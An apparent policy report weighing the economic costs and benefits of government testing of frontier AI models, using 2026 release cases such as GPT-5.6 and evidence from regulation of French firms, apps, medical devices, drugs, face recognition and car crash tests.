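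OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, seven weeks after GPT-5.4. The contents list in the GPT-5.5 system card, the safety report that accompanies the model, includes cyber evaluations by both CAISI and AISI. Tests by two governments therefore seem to have fitted into a fast release schedule, though the testers could have started before GPT-5.4 came out.

Together these figures suggest that technical testing takes days or weeks, not many months. They are much weaker evidence of how long testing delays a finished model's release, because a three-week test causes no delay if it ends before the developer has finished its own work.

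### Whether a test has delayed a release

The closest case is GPT-5.6, whose release OpenAI limited at the White House's request. OpenAI announced the delay on 26 June 2026, according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that OpenAI at first gave only around 20 organisations access. CAISI then ran additional tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*. OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July.

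Stan (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*, called GPT-5.6 the first American frontier model to clear a government access process. The White House denies that the process amounts to approval, because companies take part voluntarily. OpenAI wanted to sell the model widely but delayed doing so for 13 days because officials asked. Using the invented $5 billion figure from the earlier example, the delay would have cost OpenAI up to $178 million, minus whatever the approved partners paid.

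How much of this delay was due to testing is harder to determine. The White House asked for a limited release before CAISI ran its additional tests, so those tests did not start the delay, though they may have determined when it ended. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told CNBC that officials had tested the model and raised concerns, and that "we made many changes through the process", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI to launch GPT-5.6 after making ‘many changes’*. Some of the 13 days were therefore spent on fixes that might have been worth making anyway. Altman objected less to the testing than to "the government picking the customers", as TechCentral quotes him.

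In May 2026, before any of this happened, Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* mentioned no release delayed by CAISI's first 40 or so evaluations. That suggests such delays are rare, but the evidence is weak. Companies often keep their intended launch dates private, so outsiders wouldn't notice a week's delay. Most of those evaluations also predate the White House's interest in controlling releases, so they may not be a good guide to future delays.

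Developers have delayed their own models for longer than that. After announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic spent nine weeks strengthening its safeguards before it offered the public a comparable model, Fable 5, though no institute had told it to wait. Fable 5 was later suspended by an export control order, not by an institute.

### Thirty days and a seven-week lead

Even a month can matter because models do not stay ahead for long. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks into an index of how capable models are. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped that index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Seventeen models have led since then, up to June 2026, and their median time at the top was about seven weeks.

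A 30-day review looks most alarming when it delays only one developer's model. Suppose a new model would normally lead for 49 days before a rival overtook it. If the government holds that model for 30 days and the rival still releases on schedule, the lead shrinks to 19 days. The developer loses about 60 per cent of the time in which it could advertise the best model in the world.

However, the seven-week figure makes companies' leads look shorter than they are. Epoch AI counts a new leader whenever a model beats the previous one, even if the same company made both. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days in late 2024, and its successor o1 then led for another 98, so OpenAI stayed on top for more than six months. Epoch AI also counts very small improvements that customers might not notice, including some within the margin of error.

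The 13-day delay of GPT-5.6 shows how little a wait can matter to a company that is already ahead. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was the leading model at the time, with a score of 161.3 in Epoch AI's figures. Anthropic's Fable 5 was nearly level at 161.0, but nobody could use it until 1 July. For the first few days of the delay, customers could not get a better model than OpenAI's existing one from anyone else. The same delay would have done more harm to a company whose current model had fallen well behind.

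A delay also matters less if competitors face it too. If every American developer waited 30 days before each release, their models would come out in the same order and the same time apart. Customers would get each model a month later, but the delay would give them no reason to switch to another company under the same rule.

The burden of testing was uneven in summer 2026. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI set to launch most capable GPT model after delayed rollout* (2026) reports that Elon Musk announced the public release of Grok 4.5 on 8 July, the day before GPT-5.6 came out. Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 the same week. If officials ask one company to wait but let its rivals go ahead, that company bears the whole competitive disadvantage.

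A rule that makes all American developers wait mainly helps foreign ones, who don't have to. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and by at least four. It also found that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have lagged closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in cyber abilities at six to seven months. A 30-day wait would use up about a quarter of a four-month lead, which is a real loss but would not by itself put American companies behind.

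The effect of testing on a developer's lead depends largely on whether the delays add up. While officials review one model, its developer can keep training the next one and can use the finished model internally to help. Every release then comes out 30 days late, but the public lead shrinks by 30 days only once, however many models follow. If each review also delays work on the next model, for example because the same engineers have to deal with both, four reviews a year would add 120 days of delay, enough to erase a four-month lead within the year. People who expect testing to let China win the AI race have to assume something like this, and the fast releases of 2026 give that assumption little support so far.

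Sacks worries about processes slower than a 30-day review. After the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models in independent tests, he warned that the United States could lose its lead through too much bureaucracy, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*. His warning becomes more persuasive as the gap closes, because a month is a quarter of a four-month lead but would be all of a one-month lead.

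### Staff, computing and secrets

For a large developer, the cost of taking part, F, is small compared with the cost of a long delay. In another invented example, ten engineers who each cost $1 million a year and spend 30 days working only on a review would cost about $820,000. Even several times that amount would be far less than the delay would cost.

Computing is cheap too. Mythos Preview could use at most a billion tokens across its ten attempts at AISI's simulated corporate network. According to Engadget, GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's strongest version, costs $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. At those prices, a billion tokens would cost between $5,000 and $30,000, depending on the mix of input and output. A full evaluation includes many more tests, but the total would still be modest.

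Developers spend much more on their own testing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports using the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip to search automatically for prompts that would defeat the safeguards in general. At an assumed $2 an hour, this would cost about $1.4 million. F excludes this cost because OpenAI chose to run the search and would presumably have done so without a government test.

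Fixing what the testers find may cost more than the testing. Stricter safeguards also block some harmless requests, and customers notice. OpenAI says that Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times more potentially harmful activity than earlier models' did, and admits that they can hinder ordinary users. It does not say how much of this resulted from the government's review. If a test leads a company to add a filter that annoys paying customers, the company keeps losing money long after the test ends, and the formula does not include that loss.

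The expected loss from leaks, L, is the hardest part to estimate. It depends mainly on what the testers receive. If they send requests to a model that stays on the developer's servers, a careless official might reveal what it can do or when it is coming out, which would embarrass the developer and help competitors. If they receive the model's parameters, a thief could steal them and run the model without paying for its development. A 1 in 1,000 chance of losing something worth $10 billion is an expected loss of $10 million, so even a small risk could cost more than all the staff time.

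Trump's June order requires government access to come with protections for cybersecurity, intellectual property and confidentiality, but TechTarget noted that it left the details for later. Testing through the developer's own systems would keep most of the risks in these areas low. However, some of the deeper tests that institutes want, such as looking inside a model for signs that it recognises a test, may need riskier access.

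### Small firms and incumbents

The fixed cost, F, hardly matters to OpenAI, but it could be a serious expense for a small company because it doesn't shrink with revenue. The next table applies the formula to two imaginary developers, assuming a 30-day review, s = 0.2, F = $2 million and no leaks.

| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Extra yearly revenue from the model | $5 billion | $20 million |
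| Cost of delay | $82 million | $0.3 million |
| Cost of taking part | $2 million | $2 million |
| Total as a share of the extra revenue | 1.7 per cent | 11.6 per cent |

The delay costs both companies the same share of the model's revenue. Almost all of the difference comes from the fixed cost, which is trivial for the large company but a tenth of the small one's extra revenue.

Trevor Horwitz, who runs information security at the compliance firm TrustNet, told TechTarget that established developers can handle a review more easily because they have more resources and more mature security programmes. A small company might also wait longer for a review if an institute with few staff prioritised the best-known models.

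This is why some people are suspicious when large companies ask for mandatory tests. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* argued that OpenAI's proposal for mandatory testing by CAISI probably reflects both real safety concerns and business interests. Such tests would favour large, well-funded companies and might keep cheap Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen out of the American market. An American start-up that builds on one of those models would then have to pay more for a domestic one.

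The argument is weaker for frontier models than for AI in general. A company that trains a frontier model spends enormous sums on chips and staff, so a $2 million test would rarely decide whether it can compete. Most small AI companies adapt models that someone else trained, so a rule about new frontier models wouldn't require them to submit anything. Compulsory testing would mainly hurt the few companies in between, which can build a very capable model with little money.

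Lawmakers can exempt small companies by setting a threshold, but each kind of threshold has its own gap. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires companies to publish and report, but not to undergo government tests. Its heaviest duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A revenue threshold protects start-ups well but would miss a low-revenue company with a dangerous model.

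The EU's AI Act uses computing power instead. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10²⁴, just under that line, yet AISI found its cyber skills comparable to those of closed frontier models from a few months earlier. (The European Commission can also designate a model below the line, so the gap is not complete.)

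A threshold based on what a model can do, such as the one Trump ordered the NSA to set, tracks the actual danger most closely. But someone has to test a model to find out whether it needs testing. A short, cheap screening test that a company can run itself would solve most of this problem. It would not work if the criteria stayed classified, because a small company without contacts in Washington couldn't tell whether it was covered.

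### Flaws found before release

Government testing can also help a developer by revealing a serious flaw while there is still time to fix it quietly, as OpenAI did with the weaknesses that AISI found in GPT-5. OpenAI's own staff or its other outside testers might have found some of those weaknesses in time, so not all of the benefit can be credited to government testing.

A flaw discovered after release can be very expensive. If a model brings in an extra $5 billion a year, a 19-day shutdown like Fable 5's costs about $260 million. A review with s = 0.2 would cost about $84 million, including the $2 million for taking part. It would pay for itself if it made a shutdown of that length about 32 percentage points less likely, which is a lot to expect of any test. With s = 0.05, the review would cost about $23 million and would need to reduce the risk by only 9 points.

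This calculation leaves out lawsuits, lost trust and customers whose own products stop working when a model becomes unavailable, all of which strengthen the case for testing. But if the Fable 5 flaw was as minor as Anthropic says, the model might have passed an earlier test, and officials might still have stepped in.

OpenAI appears to consider government testing worthwhile. Hindustan Times reports that weeks before the government delayed GPT-5.6, the company was talking to officials about the importance of CAISI and of preserving its power. OpenAI would have had little reason to defend CAISI if it saw the tests mainly as a burden.

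A test can also be worth doing when it costs the developer more than it saves the developer. If criminals use a model to shut down a hospital, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the harm, and the developer may pay for little or none of it. A company that considers only its own costs and savings will therefore want less testing than the public would, even if it estimates every term in the formula correctly.

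## What studies of regulation and testing in other industries show

Governments have tested frontier models for only about three years, too short a time to measure the effect on innovation or growth. Economists have studied rules and tests in other industries over much longer periods. Most of these studies cover binding rules, and some cover full approval systems, so they are better evidence about an AI licensing law than about an institute like AISI.

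### Duties that begin at 50 employees

A French company that reaches 50 employees has to set up a works council with its own budget, form a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative, among other duties. A company with 49 employees therefore has a reason to stay small. These duties don't require an official to approve the company's products, so they are closest to level 2, the duties to publish or report, though they concern the company's staff rather than its products.

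In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen examined 182,347 French firms between 1994 and 2007, using patents to measure innovation. French firms take on a set of regulatory duties at 50 employees. Larger firms were generally more likely to have a patent, but the share of firms with one dropped suddenly just below 50 employees. Above 50, that share rose more slowly with size than it did among small firms. They did not find this slower rise in British and American data, where no similar set of duties begins at 50.

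Their second test is more convincing. They followed about 20,600 exporting manufacturers through changes in foreign demand that the firms could not control. Higher demand usually led to more patents two years later, but not at firms with 45 to 49 employees, presumably because those firms avoided growth that would have pushed them over the threshold.

The economists put these results into a growth model to estimate the effect on the whole economy. In the model, the duties work like a 2.6 per cent tax on profits and reduce total innovation by 5.7 per cent, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7 to 1.6 per cent. That is a large loss from rules unrelated to technology, but it was not observed directly and depends on the model's assumptions. The rules discouraged only small improvements. Patents for more original inventions did not fall, perhaps because a firm that is going to cross the threshold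 anyway wants to grow well past it.

Frontier developers have far more than 50 employees, and none is likely to abandon a model worth billions to avoid filing a report. The French results are more useful for designing thresholds. If all of a law's duties begin at one level of revenue or computing power, companies just below that threshold have a reason to stay there. Lawmakers could weaken that incentive by phasing the duties in. DeepSeek V4-Pro seems to have fallen just short of the EU's threshold, though there is no evidence that DeepSeek intended this.

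### Apps after the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, took effect on 25 May 2018. It applies to any company that handles the personal data of people in the EU, wherever the company is, and fines can reach 4 per cent of annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is higher. The law goes further than level 2, because it tells companies how to treat data as well as what to disclose. But developers do not have to submit their apps for testing or approval.

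Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. The number of apps disappearing rose from about 100,000 a quarter to 600,000 when the GDPR took effect, and the store lost about a third of its apps. The number of new apps then fell by 47.2 per cent.

Most of the apps that left had few users, and together they made up only about 3 per cent of the market. The fall in new apps probably mattered more, because the number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40 per cent. The economists concluded that developers can't reliably tell which apps will succeed, so a law that discourages launches also prevents some successes. They estimated that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they got from apps. But the share of new apps that asked for sensitive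 information, such as a user's location or contacts, fell from roughly 50 to 44 per cent, though it had already been falling.

The study's main weakness is the lack of a proper comparison group. In the year after the law took effect, 42.1 per cent of apps by EU developers left the store. In six countries outside the EU, including India, Japan and Israel, the figure was between 37.7 and 50 per cent. Janßen and colleagues take this to mean that the GDPR affected developers everywhere, but the apps could also have left for some other reason common to all these countries.

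A University of Oxford (2022) critique proposed Google's removal of outdated apps as a likely explanation for the drop. Google announced in December 2017 that apps would have to work with recent versions of its Android software, and it then removed many that developers had not updated. More than 116,000 apps disappeared on a single day about eight weeks before the GDPR took effect. The number of apps on Apple's store did not drop in the same way, and Apple had been removing outdated apps all along.

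This critique seriously weakens the claim that the GDPR drove out a third of all apps. It weakens the finding about new apps less, because Janßen and colleagues found that launches also fell by half on Apple's store, which Google's clean-up can't explain. But launches started to fall on both stores before the law took effect, so developers may have been preparing for it or the market may already have been slowing.

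The law had some effect. In a survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The closest parallel in AI is a broad law covering the thousands of small companies that build products on other people's models, rather than a test of new frontier models.

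### The first medical device of its kind

In the United States, a company cannot sell a high-risk medical device until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, which is level 4. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, compared the first device of each kind with later ones. According to OrthoStreams' *What’s the Real Reason for FDA Device Delays?* (2015), she used 847 approvals in 249 product categories, and the first devices dated from 1977 to 2007.

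The first device took 7.2 months, or 34 per cent, longer to get through approval. Stern estimated that a delay of this length costs a company at least 7 per cent of what it spends to bring such a device to market.

She found little sign that the delays occurred because officials needed more time to understand an unfamiliar technology. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* gives the example of implantable defibrillators, which correct dangerous heart rhythms. The FDA first approved one in 1983. From 1998 it put some modified versions in a new product category, and these were delayed like the first devices in other categories, even though officials had years of experience with the technology.

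Published guidance made much more difference. After the FDA explained what evidence it wanted for nine types of device, approval times for later devices fell by about 40 per cent, or 6.1 months, according to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*. FDAnews lists savings from 2.8 months for heart valves to 6.6 months for drug-releasing stents. Some of this improvement may come from practice, because an agency usually has to see a few devices before it can write guidance about them, but the defibrillator case suggests that practice alone is not enough.

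Uncertainty also seems to keep small companies away. They made up 6.9 to 17.2 per cent of the companies that introduced the first device of its kind, compared with 36.4 to 54.5 per cent of the equivalent group in pharmaceuticals, where the rules are older and better known.

These results are a reason to worry about the White House's unpublished framework for reviewing AI models. Every frontier model is in some respects the first of its kind. A seven-month delay would also do far more damage in AI than in medical devices, because frontier models lose their lead quickly. If Stern's findings carry over, publishing the criteria could shorten reviews considerably without making the tests easier.

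### Faster drug reviews

New drugs also need the FDA's approval, so drug review is another level 4 system. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies pay fees that fund more reviewers, and the FDA commits to deadlines. In *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues found that approval times fell from 24.2 months to 14.2 between 1991 and 2002. They credited the 1992 law and its successor with about two-thirds of the fall, most of it in the first five years.

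Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) studied 843 drug applications from 1977 to 2000 and found that each additional 100 FDA staff shortened reviews by 3.3 months. The amount of funding for staff mattered much more than its source. Congress could therefore have achieved much of the same speedup with taxpayers' money, without making the FDA depend on fees from the companies it regulates.

The 3.3-month figure can't be applied directly to AI, because the FDA is a huge agency with a long queue of applications, while AI institutes test a few frontier models for a few developers. But if a law required tests of many developers' models, a country would have to pay for many more testers to keep releases fast.

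In 2008, Tomas Philipson, Ernst Berndt and colleagues estimated that faster FDA drug reviews under the user-fee laws were worth $7 billion to $11 billion to producers and $7 billion to $20 billion to consumers. They compared these gains with the harm from nine drugs that the FDA approved and later withdrew, and concluded that the laws had been well worth it.

The study's conclusion depends heavily on one of those drugs, the arthritis medicine Vioxx. Its estimate of 1,349 deaths came from reports that patients, doctors and companies sent to the FDA, but most people who suffer side effects never report them. A separate study of patients in California implied about 39,000 to 62,000 deaths nationwide, and at that level the harm from Vioxx alone would exceed all the estimated gains from faster review. An FDA official disputed the higher numbers, and the agency might have approved Vioxx even without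 user fees. Still, a single rare error can outweigh years of faster approvals, which is relevant to AI because the institutes test mainly for rare but severe harms.

Deadlines can also make such errors more likely. Drugs that the FDA approved just before a deadline were two to seven times more likely to receive a "black box" warning, its most serious kind, according to Harvard Magazine's account of research by Daniel Carpenter and colleagues. The researchers found that these drugs had not looked riskier from the start, so reviewers short of time had apparently approved drugs that needed a closer look.

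The FDA's experience suggests that Congress should not rely only on a deadline like the one in the Gottheimer–Lawler bill to keep reviews of AI models short. More staff can reduce delays without forcing reviewers to guess.

### When testing is worth the delay

Europe and the United States have required different amounts of testing for the same medical devices, which lets economists compare the two. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, found signs that the stricter American tests produced valuable information about each device's quality. Testing also raised companies' costs and kept devices off the market for longer. In their model, American policy was close to optimal, while Europe would have gained from more testing. Monitoring devices after they went on sale could have brought further benefits.

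Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, compared types of medical device that the FDA had deregulated with types that it had not. Deregulation led to more and better new technology, especially from smaller and less experienced companies. More companies entered the market, and procedures that used the devices became cheaper. In an earlier draft, Rogers reported no significant increase in serious injuries or deaths.

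Both results may be right, because the devices the FDA deregulated were established types. Testing is most useful when nobody knows how a product will behave, and less useful once doctors have used similar products for 20 years. A frontier model is closer to a new type of device, while a customer service chatbot built on a two-year-old model is closer to an established one. Governments that require AI testing should therefore be ready to drop the requirement as models age, particularly when anyone can already download a model with the same abilities.

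The evidence on Europe's newer, stricter device rules is weaker. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* notes that until 2026 the claim that delays under these rules reduce innovation rested largely on companies' self-reports. A patent's term starts when the company applies for it, so a longer assessment leaves less time to sell the device under patent. One of the new studies in 2026 used an economic model to estimate that three extra years of protection for the highest-risk devices would increase development for the European market by about 13 per cent.

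Claims about the cost of testing AI have a similar weakness, because most come from companies and officials who have taken a side. No outsider has yet measured that cost, and an economic model can only show what would follow if its assumptions were right.

### The Porter hypothesis

The Harvard economist Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued in 1995 that well-designed environmental rules could make companies more competitive. A factory that pollutes is often wasting material or energy. A rule against pollution forces managers to look for the waste, and the savings may cover part or all of the cost of complying. If other countries later adopt similar rules, companies that adapted first can sell their technology there.

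Porter and van der Linde limited this claim to rules that set a goal and let companies decide how to meet it, encourage continuous improvement, and leave as little uncertainty as possible about what the regulator wants. The last condition fits Stern's findings about published guidance.

Other economists objected that a company shouldn't need a law to make it save money. If a cleaner process were cheaper, they argued, some competitor would already be using it. Porter replied that managers have limited time and information and often miss such opportunities. That is surely true of some companies, but regulators may not be able to tell which ones.

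The evidence is mixed. *Impact of Regulatory Changes on Innovations in the Medical Device Industry* cites American environmental rules and British drug regulation as cases where regulation helped companies, but does not test this claim. In 1997 Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer found that American industries spent more on research after their environmental compliance costs rose, but did not produce noticeably more patents. The extra research may have gone into meeting the rules.

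Studies of employment law have produced equally conflicting results. Aghion and colleagues describe research that found innovation rose as job protection laws gradually spread across American states, possibly because employees took more risks when they were harder to dismiss. Other economists studied the same legal changes and found that employment and productivity fell. In France, Aghion and colleagues found that regulation shifted innovation towards labour-saving technology, as one would expect when employing people becomes more expensive.

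It is fairly plausible that rules change what companies invent, but there is much less support for the stronger claim that rules leave companies better off overall. In a small example from AI, the filter that Anthropic trained during the suspension of Fable 5 gave customers a safer product that was somewhat more annoying to use.

An AI rule might work better if it set a goal, such as how hard a safeguard must be to defeat, and let developers find the cheapest way to reach it. Regulators would need a good test of whether a developer had met the goal, so this kind of rule depends on the measurement work that institutes already do.

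### Tests of faces and cars

Face-recognition testing is closer to the work of AI institutes than drug approval is. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has tested face-recognition software since 2000. Developers submit their algorithms voluntarily, which puts the programme at level 1. NIST runs the algorithms on photographs the developers have not seen, then publishes the results under the developers' names.

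In 2018 NIST reported on 127 face-recognition algorithms from 39 developers. The best failed to find the right person in about 0.2 per cent of searches, compared with 4 per cent in 2014. NIST credited the gain to a newer type of neural network, which developers would surely have adopted even without the tests. Public rankings may have led them to adopt it sooner, but it is impossible to say how much sooner without a similar group of developers that nobody tested.

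Public testing did not drive developers away either. A year later, NIST's study of how accuracy varied between demographic groups covered 189 algorithms from 99 developers. This shows that companies were willing to risk a bad public result. It does not measure the industry's sales, and the two reports covered partly different kinds of software.

The 2019 study also influenced the argument over regulation, because it found that many algorithms wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. In 2020 Washington State passed a law requiring companies that supply face recognition to public agencies to let independent testers examine it (level 3). But San Francisco had banned its own agencies from using the technology seven months before NIST published the study. The United States still has no general system for approving face-recognition algorithms.

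The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has published crash-test results for new cars since 1979. It buys the cars from dealers, so it doesn't need the manufacturers' cooperation, just as AISI can download an open-weight model without asking the developer. The programme is outside the four levels because the tests don't oblige manufacturers to do anything.

In 1994 Charles Kahane, a statistician at NHTSA, studied actual head-on collisions between cars of similar weight. He found that the driver of a car with a good crash-test score was 20 to 25 per cent less likely to die than the driver of a car with a poor one. Comparing two drivers in the same crash rules out differences in speed or road conditions. The study does not show that publishing the scores made cars safer. Scores improved during the 1980s, but compulsory safety standards also changed.

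Manufacturers sometimes complain that a test is impossible to pass. When Euro NCAP, a programme backed by several European governments, published its first ratings in February 1997, carmakers said its criteria were too strict for any car to earn four stars. Volvo's S40 earned four stars that July, so the complaint was clearly wrong. The test probably did not cause the improvement, though, because Volvo must have designed most of the car before it saw the ratings.

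The US government has crash-tested cars for more than four decades without introducing a licensing system. Compulsory crash standards already existed when the ratings began, and American carmakers still certify for themselves that their cars meet those standards. The testing did lead to a level 2 duty in 2005, when Congress required manufacturers to show the government's ratings on new cars' window stickers. The American experience is perhaps the best evidence from another industry that a government can keep testing products without taking control of their release.

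Published test results might put less commercial pressure on AI developers than crash ratings put on carmakers, though. People buying a car want to survive a crash, so a manufacturer can earn back the cost of a good rating. A bank gains little from knowing that the AI model it uses won't help a stranger make anthrax. It may care much more about whether the model gives correct answers, which AI institutes mostly don't test.

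### What the EU's AI Act might cost

Direct evidence about AI law is scarce, and the best-known estimates date from 2021, before the EU adopted its AI Act. They concern high-risk systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. The duties for these systems mostly resemble level 2, though some systems need an outside assessment before they go on sale. In a study for the European Commission, Andrea Renda and colleagues estimated that compliance could raise the cost of such a system by up to about 17 per cent. The top of the range that Dean Ball cited probably comes from that study.

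The Center for Data Innovation, an American think tank that usually opposes heavy technology regulation, gave a much higher estimate. In *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), Benjamin Mueller predicted that the act would cost €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20 per cent. He also estimated that a business with yearly sales of €10 million could spend up to €400,000 on one high-risk system.

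Both the total and the €400,000 depend on how much of the required work companies have already done. Most of the €400,000 would pay for a quality management system, the procedures a company uses to control and document its work. A medical device maker already has one, but a small software company might not. Researchers from the Centre for European Policy Studies, which had led the Commission's study, replied that the 17 per cent was a maximum for companies that met none of the requirements. It also applied only to high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to make up 5 to 15 per cent of all AI systems.

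If high-risk systems account for 10 per cent of AI spending and every company pays the full 17 per cent on them, the Act adds 1.7 per cent to total AI spending. If companies already do half the required work, it adds less than 1 per cent. In both cases, the increase for European AI as a whole is far below 17 per cent, but a small company whose only product is high-risk could still face the full amount.

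Nobody has been able to check the estimates against experience. Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but that summer the EU postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. One reason was that the technical standards explaining how to comply were not ready, so companies would have had to comply without knowing exactly what would satisfy the regulator. The same problem slowed the first medical devices. The postponement shows that European governments took the complaints about cost seriously, but not that the complaints were accurate.

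The estimates also leave out frontier models. The Commission's original proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose AI. The EU added them during negotiations, and they took effect on a separate timetable, along with the AI Office's powers to evaluate models. An estimate of what it costs a bank to document its lending software is therefore a poor guide to what it costs OpenAI to have a model tested.

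### How far the results apply to AI

Binding rules can reduce innovation, and small companies tend to suffer most. The French study supports this well, and Rogers found much the same when the FDA removed rules. People who expect AI licensing to slow developers can reasonably cite these studies and Stern's. But a critic who uses them against AISI or CAISSI has to explain why a voluntary test would have the same effects as a binding rule. American pressure on developers during 2026 could be part of that explanation.

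Supporters of the institutes also need stronger evidence that testing improves products. Face-recognition and crash tests show that public testing can continue for decades alongside an innovative industry, but neither had a good comparison group. They are much better evidence that testing did no serious harm than that it made products better. Both programmes also published their results routinely, while AI institutes keep most of theirs private, so any benefit from public rankings would be smaller for AI.

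Exact figures from other industries are hard to apply to AI because the industries differ in speed and scale. A drug can earn money for more than a decade, so its maker can survive a year-long review, whereas a frontier model may have a better rival within weeks. But frontier developers can afford lawyers and test engineers that an app developer or a small device maker can't.

Governments could collect better evidence by having their institutes publish the dates on which each review began and ended, even a few months late. Researchers could then compare reviewed models with similar ones that had no review, and measure how long testing delays a release and whether tested models needed fewer repairs afterwards. Economists used this kind of difference in the studies of French firms and medical devices. It also arose in summer 2026, when the release of GPT-5.6 was delayed for officials while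 some rival models went ahead.

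## Whether public testing raises trust, adoption and growth

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote that Britain will get the full benefit of AI only if it spreads through the economy, and that "this will not happen if AI is not trusted". Public testing can help in this way only if it makes buyers more confident, lack of confidence is what holds those buyers back, and their use of AI raises output. The claim that mistrust is what holds firms back is the weakest part of the argument.

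### Buyers who can't judge quality

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained in *The Market for "Lemons"* how uncertainty about quality can ruin a market. Sellers of used cars know which ones are bad ("lemons", in American slang), but buyers don't, so buyers will pay only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price. The average car on the market then gets worse, buyers offer less, and more good cars leave the market.

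AI systems can have the same problem. A hospital can watch a salesman demonstrate a system, but it can't easily tell how often the system will make mistakes with its own patients.

Suppose a hospital is choosing between two suppliers of software that summarises medical letters (the figures here are invented). Supplier A's software is accurate, so it is worth £100,000 a year to the hospital, and it costs A £70,000 to provide. Supplier B's software makes so many mistakes that it is worth only £20,000, but it costs B just £10,000. The hospital can't tell which is which, so it will pay no more than the average value, £60,000. A would lose money at that price, so it withdraws. A couldn't prove its quality by asking for £80,000, because B could ask for the same.

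With a reliable test, the hospital can safely pay A between £70,000 and £100,000. A's software is worth £30,000 more than it costs to provide, while B's is worth only £10,000 more, so the test creates an extra £20,000 a year for the hospital and its supplier to share.

The test matters much less if the hospital already has a good idea of which supplier is better. If it were 80 per cent sure that A's software was the accurate one, it would pay A up to £84,000, and A could stay in the market without a test. In this example, A has to withdraw only if the hospital is less than 62.5 per cent sure.

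Akerlof pointed out that brand names and guarantees can also reassure buyers. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence Adoption Research* (2026) reports that some British firms trust widely used AI systems and big brands more. An independent test is therefore most valuable to a good supplier that few people have heard of, and OpenAI probably has less need of one than a start-up does.

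There is decent evidence from outside AI that buyers use public quality ratings. In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grades for restaurants to display in their windows. The economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found that customers began to consider hygiene when choosing where to eat and that restaurants' inspection scores rose. They also reported fewer hospital admissions for food poisoning, but Daniel Ho and colleagues later attributed that fall largely to an earlier salmonella outbreak, which had made admissions unusually high before the grades were introduced. It is therefore much less clear that the grades improved people's health.

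### Why companies measure too little

Suppose the test of the two suppliers' software costs £500,000. No hospital would pay that much to gain £20,000 a year, but 100 hospitals together would gain £2 million a year. They could split the bill, but a hospital that refused to contribute could still read the published results, so each has a reason to wait for the others to pay. Economists call such results a public good, because one hospital's use leaves just as much for the others and it is hard to exclude those that don't pay.

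Supplier A might pay for the test, since winning 100 hospitals could earn it up to £3 million a year. But the hospitals would wonder whether A had picked a test it knew it would pass. B could also pay another testing firm for a flattering result, since firms that rely on suppliers for income have a reason to keep them happy.

Companies also have little incentive to invent better tests. If a developer spends a year working out how to measure whether a model leaks confidential data, rivals can copy the method as soon as the developer publishes it. But if the developer keeps the method secret, buyers can't use it to compare products.

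Private groups and universities still publish many AI benchmarks, and Epoch AI's index lists more than 50 of them. The argument for public funding is strongest for the tests these groups are least likely to provide, such as those that need classified information or access to unreleased models.

### What public measurement has returned

NIST has tried for decades to calculate what its measurement work is worth. Its summary (NIST 2009, later updated) lists 16 studies of its laboratories' projects from 2000 to 2010. On average, the benefits were 47 times the costs.

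That average is a poor guide to a typical project. Five of the 16 studies reported ratios above 100, and the other 11 average only about 7.5. The median is 8.5. Two of the five highest ratios, 109 and 249, come from separate studies of the same method for controlling who can use which parts of a computer system. NIST also chose projects that it thought had affected industry, so its failures are probably missing from the list.

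To calculate a benefit-to-cost ratio, researchers usually ask users of NIST's work how much it saves or earns them, then divide the total by what the work cost. For a study of NIST's calibration service for electricity meters, for example, they collected estimates from meter manufacturers, electric utilities and state utility commissions. The benefits came to $3.3 million a year and the service cost $80,000, a ratio of 41 to 1.

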